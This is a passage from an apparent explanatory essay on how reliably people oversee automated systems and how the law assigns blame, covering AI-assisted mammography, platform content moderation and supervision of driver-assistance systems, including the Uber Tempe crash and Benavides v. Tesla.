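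The patient's lawyer could point instead to the 71% that the same readers found unaided, and argue that a competent radiologist would have seen this cancer. The choice between these two standards could decide the case. The unaided standard is attractive because hospitals tell patients that a doctor reads their scans, and a doctor who sees less because software found nothing is a poor safeguard against the software's errors. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole profession's usual conduct can fall short of reasonable care. But negligence also requires a precaution that the radiologist failed to take, and a radiologist can hardly avoid the software's influence just by being told to.

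Sometimes there was nothing to see. In the study of 46 interval cancers, radiologists went back to the earlier screening scans, knowing that each woman had later been diagnosed. They sorted the cancers as follows:

| What the earlier scan showed | Cancers |
|---|---|
| A cancer that the reader should have reported | 8 (17%) |
| Slight but significant signs | 10 (22%) |
| Slight signs that were not specific to cancer | 9 (20%) |
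| No visible sign | 19 (41%) |

Only the cancers in the first two groups, 18 of the 46, had much chance of being detected at screening. The true number may be lower, because signs are easier to see when the radiologist already knows a cancer is there. A patient with an interval cancer therefore has to show that it was visible at screening before it is useful to ask how carefully the radiologist looked.

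Whether the radiologist was negligent also depends on what the AI displayed. If it marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the radiologist had a specific reason to examine that spot and should be able to explain why it looked harmless. If it marked nothing, the complaint has to be about the radiologist's search as a whole. The tool's performance may also have changed without the radiologist knowing. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook changes after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on separate scans representative of its own patients.

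### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output

A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's output has at least searched it without the AI's influence. A plaintiff could accuse a radiologist or hospital of failing to take this specific precaution. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own experiment in Milan found little benefit.

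Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues ran that experiment in 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested grades up or down by one category, a change small enough to be plausible. The radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own judgment in half of the readings with altered grades, and after making it in the other half.

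AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that radiologists followed the AI's wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own judgment. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct judgment for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A difference of four readings could easily be chance. Radiologists might also have made some of the 65 errors without the AI, in which case the benefit of judging first was even smaller.

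Heatmaps appeared to help much more, reducing the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists always saw them in the last session, when they were reading the same scans for the third time. The heatmaps may also have revealed which grades the researchers had altered. If they still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could contradict an altered grade, whereas a real AI error might come with a heatmap that supports it. Pesapane warns that such a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

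Other studies confirm that people can still change a judgment they have already reached. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-ray images before seeing an AI system's opinion. Wrong opinions then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students, while correct opinions raised it by 13.4 points. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), ten trainee radiologists graded mammograms, then reconsidered them with AI four weeks later while able to see their first grades. The trainees kept 90.3% of those grades. Their agreement with experts improved a little, though a second look without AI might have improved it too.

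A radiologist who grades a scan correctly may still choose the wrong treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees received some wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases in which they graded the scan correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should have the radiologist record both a grade and a recommendation before seeing the AI's output.

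When the AI misses a cancer altogether, reading the images before seeing its output may help radiologists more than the Milan result suggests. A radiologist can reasonably defer to the AI on a grade that is one category off, but would probably find it harder to dismiss a lump they had already marked just because the AI found nothing there. The Milan experiment didn't test this, and the Nottingham readers did their unaided reading six weeks before they saw the AI's output, not immediately before.

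Whether radiologists lose time by reading the scan before they see the AI's marks depends on whether the AI was saving them any. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks first, and reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan. Reading the scan first could lose most of those 43 seconds. *Sharper Screening* reports no such saving in Gommers's experiment. Reading took an average of 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

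If radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the AI's result, at worst they would have to read it twice. That would add about 30 seconds per woman, or a little over eight hours per 1,000 women, and cost about $2,000 at $4 a minute. Suppose the AI misses one visible cancer per 1,000 women and each late diagnosis does $200,000 of harm. Under the Hand formula, radiologists should then read first if doing so raises the chance of catching that cancer by more than about one percentage point. The two-point difference in the Milan experiment would be enough if it were real. Restoring the Nottingham readers to their unaided performance, a gain of 32 points, would prevent about $64,000 of harm for the same $2,000.

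Where radiologists are scarce, extra reading time may do more harm than the added wages reflect, because other patients might wait longer for their scans. If every reading in MASAI's AI-supported group had taken twice as long, the 44% saving in workload would have disappeared. Glancing at the AI's marks after a full reading should take much less time than a second reading, so the actual increase is probably smaller. But if the software displays its marks as soon as the scan opens, the radiologist can't read the scan without them first, and only the hospital or the developer can change that.

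## How reliably do content moderators catch errors?

A content moderator's measured accuracy depends on who checks the decisions, because usually no later event shows whether the moderator was right to delete a post. A radiologist's mistake, by contrast, may be discovered when the patient develops cancer.

On most large platforms, software screens posts first. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software immediately removes posts it rates as almost certain violations. Trained moderators judge the less certain ones and any posts that users have reported, and they hear appeals from users who think a removal was wrong.

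People do more of the work where meaning depends on context. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, automation made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, but 49% of those for hateful conduct and only 15% of those for bullying and harassment.

### Seconds per post

Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 Snapchat moderators as each judged 2,400 short written posts. The moderators took 18 seconds per post on average. When they saw only the post, the fastest moderator averaged under seven seconds and the slowest averaged 45. At 18 seconds per post, a moderator working seven hours without a break would cover about 1,400 posts.

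Reported workloads at Facebook have been lighter. In 2019, Casey Newton of The Verge described a contractor's office in Phoenix where a moderator handled about 1,500 posts a week, or 300 a day. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that Facebook's 15,000 reviewers checked about three million items a day, or 200 each. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would allow roughly two minutes per item, though some items are long videos.

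Other moderators describe much tighter limits. Candie Frazier, who reviewed TikTok videos for a contractor, alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that she worked 12-hour shifts, had no more than 25 seconds per video and watched several at once. Nobody can watch a three-minute video properly in 25 seconds, so a moderator who misses a violation near the end can best defend the mistake by pointing to the time limit.

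### What platforms publish about accuracy

Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett applied that rate to the three million items reviewed each day and estimated 300,000 daily mistakes.

Meta now publishes its "precision", the share of removed posts that really broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The figure combines decisions by people and by software, so it doesn't measure the moderators' accuracy separately. It also covers only removals, so a moderator who leaves a death threat up doesn't lower it, and a platform could raise it by deleting only the most blatant violations.

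TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", Social Media Today reports. But in the same six months it reversed its decisions in 46.2% of 15.4 million user complaints, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that compiles the platforms' own data.

Both percentages could be right. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly, and 50 users appeal, including 23 of the 24. It would reverse 46% of the appealed removals even though 97.6% of all its removals were correct. The actual totals are harder to reconcile. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. It removed 104 million uploads in the following half-year, and 2.4% of those would be only 2.5 million. Users can also complain about closed accounts or limits on a post's reach, which may explain some of the gap.

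European law requires platforms to report far more about their moderation software than about their human moderators. Maynard explains that the standard reporting template includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation (recall is the share of violations that a system finds). For human moderators, it covers only how many there are and which languages they cover. Calabrese and colleagues also note that platforms don't publish data on moderators' performance.

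Their own experiment is one of the few to measure this. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. But 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%. It would be more useful to know how often moderators cleared the other 10%, which the system had wrongly flagged.

### Why a reversal rate is not a catch rate

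Across the large platforms that disclosed outcomes, users won 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the law provides, but it doesn't measure what share of the system's errors the reviewers caught.

Suppose 1,000 users appeal against automatic removals, and the software was wrong in 400 of those cases. Two moderators could produce the same reversal rate in very different ways:

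| Moderator | Wrong removals reversed | Correct removals reversed | Reversal rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 350 of 400 | 50 of 600 | 40% | 88% |
| Guessing | 160 of 400 | 240 of 600 | 40% | 40% |

To tell them apart, the platform has to know which removals were wrong. It could find out by including in the queue some posts for which the correct decision is already settled.

Many wrong removals also never reach a moderator, because the user doesn't appeal. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored about 786,000 after complaints. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten worldwide was a mistake. If that rate also held in the EU a few months earlier, Facebook wrongly removed about 2.4 million items there, and complaints corrected at most a third of those mistakes.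 The true share is probably lower, since Meta notes that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

Reversal rates are even less informative about harmful posts that stay up. Facebook users filed 1.9 million complaints about its decisions to keep posts they had reported, and Facebook then removed the post in just under 10% of cases. That figure excludes violations that nobody reported and those that users reported but didn't pursue after Facebook kept the post.

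Few people take a dispute outside the platform. Maynard counts about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 decided complaints. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears such disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content between April 2025 and March 2026. Courthouse News puts the disagreement rate at 70% across more than 1,400 cases of reported hate speech that platforms had left up, ranging from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. These percentages probably exaggerate how often platforms are wrong, because people who persist this far are likely to have stronger cases than most. But they show that many violations stayed up after a report and whatever review followed it.

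### When moderators disagree

Some of these "errors" are disputes about what a rule means. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In 2016, Björn Ross and colleagues asked internet users to identify hate speech about refugees and found alphas between 0.18 and 0.29. In 2017, Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues had crowdworkers look for personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions and found an alpha of 0.45.

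Trained moderators with a detailed rulebook should agree more often. Newton reported that auditors at the Phoenix office re-examined 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions every week. Facebook measured accuracy as the share of these decisions that the auditors agreed with. Its target was 95%, and the office usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

Auditors make mistakes too. If a moderator and an auditor are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18% of posts. The auditor will be wrong in half of those cases. If every disagreement is counted as the moderator's error, the moderator's error rate will appear to be 18% when it is really 10%.

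Meta acknowledges in *Precision* (2025) that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes. It may have two people label a post and ask a third to break a tie, which settles the label but doesn't show that the outvoted person was careless. The labelling standard can also change. In late 2025 Meta reported more nudity and graphic violence on its platforms, and attributed the rise largely to better reviewer training, which had changed how people labelled the samples.

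A moderator should have a defence for a judgment call on a borderline joke or an ambiguous insult, just as a doctor has one for following a respectable minority practice. An audit is much better evidence of carelessness if the moderator approved something that every trained colleague would have removed.

### Seeing the software's explanation first

The Snapchat moderators judged some posts with no explanation, some with the rule the post supposedly broke, and some with highlighted words showing the target and type of abuse. The researchers prepared these explanations themselves and deliberately made some wrong, including those for posts that broke no rule.

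Highlighting saved moderators 1.3 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Quoting the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at the quoted rule only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations.

The moderators did better than radiologists who were given wrong AI advice, perhaps because a moderator can read a short post in seconds and see that the highlighting makes no sense. But the software never labeled a hateful post as harmless. That kind of false reassurance did the most damage in mammography, and we can't tell from this experiment whether moderators would resist it.

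People with less experience may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite work by Han Wang and others in which wrong explanations risked changing crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. A single suggested label may also pull people who report illegal content toward that label, according to *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). The paper examines an alternative that sets out arguments without recommending an answer.

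Good suggestions can correct some of a moderator's own biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and businesses from the Chinese review site Dianping. Without suggestions, participants showed several biases towards the business, which was usually the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves from real moderators' judgments and made sure they were good, so the experiment doesn't show what bad suggestions would do.

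### Long shifts and disturbing material

Moderators spend their shifts on the posts most likely to be hateful, violent or sexual. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators and found that those more frequently exposed to distressing content reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

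The evidence that this exposure causes errors is less direct. A moderator who sleeps badly because of what they saw yesterday will probably concentrate less well today, and one who dreads the next video has a reason to stop watching early. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and make them focus on some types of violation at the expense of others. But platforms don't publish accuracy by hour of the shift. Anthropic measured the sharpest comparable decline among programmers approving an agent's commands, who weren't looking at anything upsetting.

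In 2020, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tested an interface that blurred images until the reviewer chose to reveal part of them. It reduced reviewers' exposure to harmful images while keeping them fast and accurate. A platform that could protect its moderators this way without losing accuracy would struggle to argue that doing so was too great a burden.

### Why negligence law seldom reaches the moderator

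Suppose a moderator approves a death threat after looking at it for half a second, and the writer later attacks the person threatened. The victim would struggle to show that the moderator owed them a duty, because American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from others' violence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about the Islamic State's use of social media, the US Supreme Court said the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring platforms to cut off customers after discovering that those customers were using the service illegally.

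An exception covers people who take on a protective task and do it carelessly, if their carelessness increases the danger or the victim relies on them. Cecilia Barnes tried to use it after her former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo executive promised to have the profiles removed, but they stayed up. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court let her pursue a claim based on the promise but not a negligence claim.

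Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had blocked the negligence claim. Congress passed the law in 1996 to stop courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's posts. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, so the immunity covers doing it badly, even after a warning. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received death threats because a hoaxer had put his phone number on advertisements mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. He complained repeatedly that AOL was too slow to remove them, but he still lost his case.

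Section 230 immunity doesn't cover everything a platform does. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents said a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. They were able to sue because their claim concerned the app's design, not anyone's post. Omnilert's reviewers probably couldn't rely on Section 230 either, since the company's own software produced the alert about the bag of chips.

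A user who sues a moderator for wrongly removing a post faces different obstacles. Section 230 also protects removals made in good faith, and the terms of service usually give the platform wide discretion. The loss is usually only financial or emotional, which weakens the case for a duty of care. The user seldom learns which moderator made the decision, and would normally sue the company anyway.

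In Europe, a platform can lose its immunity if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so a moderator who sees such a post and leaves it up may expose the employer to a claim. Users can also seek compensation from a platform that breaks the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, but it doesn't specify how many people or how much money they must devote to this. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed this in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, in response to a question about TikTok's changes. None of these duties falls on the moderator personally.

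### The loss in the Hand formula

The loss from a moderation error varies enormously, and much of it is hard to price. Suppose a moderator costs $20 an hour, so another 18 seconds costs 10 cents. Suppose also that the software is wrong about one post in ten and that the extra time raises the moderator's catch rate by ten percentage points. The second look then prevents 1% of the average loss from an error. With assumed losses, that gives:

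| Error | Average loss | Harm prevented by a second look | Worth 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo removed | $1 | 1 cent | No |
| Small trader's account closed | $500 | $5 | Yes |
| Threat left up | $200 | $2 | Yes |

The $200 figure for a threat comes from assuming that one wrongly approved threat in 10,000 leads to a $2 million injury. The other 9,999 may frighten people but cause no harm that a court would readily compensate. A careful moderator would spend less time on the photographs and more on the threats, but that is hard under a quota that allows the same time for every item.

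If a platform wrongly removes ten million photographs and each removal costs the user a dollar, users lose $10 million in total, but nobody will sue over a dollar. Reviewing each photograph a second time would cost more than it saved. Correcting the software could still be well worth the money, but the platform has little legal reason to do it.

Immunity reduces what the platform expects to pay, but it doesn't reduce the injury to the person attacked after a threat. The Hand formula includes that injury, so the moderator who approved the threat in half a second was careless under the formula, although an American court would probably never rule on the question.

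### Replacing moderators with AI

By February 2025, TikTok was cutting trust-and-safety jobs and moving the work to AI, according to the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025). Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, when 94.1% of removals involved no human review. In November 2026, Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) described dismissed workers fighting back.

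Meta has moved in the same direction. AI did half of its content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a plan narrower than that headline suggests, to hand over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report.

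Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The average advantage is smaller. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users find wrong removals harder to fix than before. Both accounts could be accurate, since a system can do better than people on average but worse in some languages.

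Under the Digital Services Act, platforms can't decide appeals by automated means alone, and Meta says people will keep making the most complex, high-impact decisions.

Moderators will look worse if they review only the difficult cases. Suppose they judge 900 easy posts with a 5% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 40% error rate, for an average of 8.5%. If AI takes over the easy posts, their error rate will rise to 40% even if they work just as carefully.

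## How reliably do drivers supervise driver-assistance systems, and who is blamed after a crash?

Drivers pay less attention to the road as they get used to a car that steers and brakes for itself. When such a car crashes, investigators, prosecutors and juries have tended to put most of the blame on the driver.

The driver has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake and take over, often within a few seconds, rather than approve an output beforehand. The engineering body SAE International calls this arrangement Level 2 automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, gives SAE's definition in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026): the system continuously helps with steering and speed, but the driver remains fully responsible for driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2, though their names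 may suggest more automation.

At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system asks. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to do so. At Level 4, the vehicle handles its own failures without a standby driver, within the conditions it is built for. A manufacturer may therefore allow a driver to read email at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver who does so is no longer supervising the system as required.

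Most drivers who supervise these systems also have no deployer. A hospital sets a radiologist's workload and a platform sets a moderator's quota, but no organization schedules breaks for a person driving their own Tesla. The developer sets the driver's task directly through the car's design.

### Attention over the first month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 20 volunteers driving over a month and published the results in 2020. Ten drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the middle of its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once used to the system, they were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when steering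 themselves.

Ten drivers is a small sample, and a person with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. A 2021 study by Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched Autopilot off, and measured where they looked. With Autopilot on, about 22% of their glances down or towards the central screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with about 4% when they were driving manually. Earlier research at Virginia Tech found that, in ordinary driving, looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

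Some of this is reasonable, because a car that holds its own lane doesn't need the driver to check its position every second. But the driver is there to step in when the car makes a mistake, and a long glance away from the road is as likely to happen then as at any other time.

### Taking over in time

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments on how quickly people take back control and reported an average of 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. The range was much wider when there was no emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over in a simulator at their own pace, and the times ranged from about two seconds to almost 26 seconds.

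A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 250 feet in 2.7 seconds. Most of these experiments began with an alarm, but a Level 2 system can fail without giving one, which leaves the driver in the same position as Skitka's students when their aid gave no prompt. The takeover times measure how fast people respond once they know something is wrong, so a driver who has to discover the problem will need at least that long.

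Drivers who watch the road can still fail to prevent a crash. Trent Victor and colleagues tested 76 people on a Volvo test track in 2018. Each drove for about half an hour in a car that steered and braked almost perfectly, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then a car ahead swerved to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the system would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Telling some participants about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent the crashes.

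### Systems that check whether the driver is watching

Carmakers monitor drivers to keep them attentive. For years Tesla relied on a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how owners swapped tips for fooling the sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

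Cameras that watch the driver's face detect distraction better than systems that rely on the steering wheel. In tests that the motoring association AAA published in 2022, camera systems warned a distracted driver about 50 seconds sooner. At 60 mph, a car travels more than four-fifths of a mile in that time. Good safeguards were still rare in March 2024, when IIHS rated those on 14 partial automation systems and graded 11 "poor" and none "good".

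Drivers also learn how to satisfy a system that monitors their attention. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot over a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the car to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and they learned to fit distractions between warnings. A log from such a car would show that the driver had promptly answered every warning, but not whether the driver had looked at the road.

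### What the federal regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reviewed 956 crashes reported to involve Autopilot and closed its investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
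| The front of the Tesla hit something, and an attentive driver had time to avoid it or soften the impact | 211 (45%) |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 (31%) |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. In all 59, an attentive driver who needed the average 2.7 seconds to take over would have had more than two seconds left before the impact.

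These figures don't measure how often drivers catch the system's mistakes, because the review leaves out drivers who noticed a mistake and braked in time to avoid a crash. The 956 crashes would look much the same whether Autopilot drivers caught nearly all of the system's mistakes or only half of them.

NHTSA attributed the failures partly to Autopilot itself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes its conclusion that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". The system did so much of the driving that it encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on them were weak. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" led people to trust it too much. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it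 was designed for. NHTSA then opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes involving cars that had received the fix.

NHTSA's later investigations have focused on errors that the driver is supposed to catch. In January 2025 it stepped up an inquiry into Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after two fatal night-time collisions with stationary cars. Ford had designed the system to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the driver was the main safeguard against hitting one. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 58 reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights. In March 2026 an inquiry into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, covering 3.2 million cars, moved to the stage that can lead to a recall, according to Electrek's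 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use. Those crashes killed about two dozen people.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Because the car was a prototype, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat with the same job as a Level 2 driver, to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg.

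The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg. The car is travelling at about 45 mph. |
| 5.6 to about 1 | The system labels her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. It forgets her earlier path with each new label, and the car does not slow down for her. |
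| About 1 | The system works out that it will hit her. It holds back braking for a second, to guard against false alarms, and alerts Vasquez. She looks up. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking because its radar could have interfered with the test equipment, so only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time.

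An attentive driver probably would have stopped the car in time. It was travelling at 45 mph and was about 113 metres from Herzberg when the system detected her. A driver who took the average 2.7 seconds to react would have travelled 55 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 30 metres, so the car would have stopped almost 30 metres short of her. Police re-enacted the scene four days later at the same time of night, and the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from at least 194 metres. That driver was going slowly and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but does not show how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

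Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for much of the trip. The authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She wasn't watching the road on either account, but if her lawyers were right, her employer had helped create the distraction.

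The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

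Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each car and encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the rules. It then cut the crew to one. It had banned phones and said it checked camera footage at random, but it couldn't show investigators a record of any phone check. An unenforced ban does little to keep an operator attentive, and even an operator who obeys it will become less alert after hours of watching an empty road, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

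Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor said. The defence answered that a crash had been bound to happen eventually with one person in the car.

Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. By pleading guilty to it, Vasquez admitted a more culpable state of mind than criminal negligence, but she did not have to admit causing the death. No civil jury divided the fault, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. The NTSB's findings don't settle civil liability either, since federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Vasquez was the only person a court punished, which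 is why writers on the moral crumple zone often cite her case.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on while on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped the phone and reached to the floor for it.

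The Tesla went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. According to the district court's order, the Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning and never applied its emergency brakes.

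McGee blamed himself at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. He knew that Autopilot would not stop at signs and that watching for them was his job, but he believed that it would stop for a parked car.

Autopilot sounds a warning when it detects that the driver is inattentive, and it shuts off after the driver ignores several warnings. Tesla calls this a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

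Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom let them argue that Autopilot's design was defective, mainly because it worked on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to make sure drivers were watching. One of their experts said a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible, although McGee was no longer a party to the case. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports"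 it.

The plaintiffs tried the case against Tesla on strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so the jury did not find Tesla negligent. Strict liability still overlaps with negligence. One of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to asking whether Tesla skipped a precaution worth taking.

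### The arguments on appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in August 2026.

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, and he admitted that he could have avoided the Tahoe by looking up. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, conceded that drivers used phones at the wheel before Autopilot existed, and other drivers still run that stop sign without it. Another expert, Mary Cummings, testified that McGee had reached for the phone because he thought the car would make up for his inattention, but McGee never said so.

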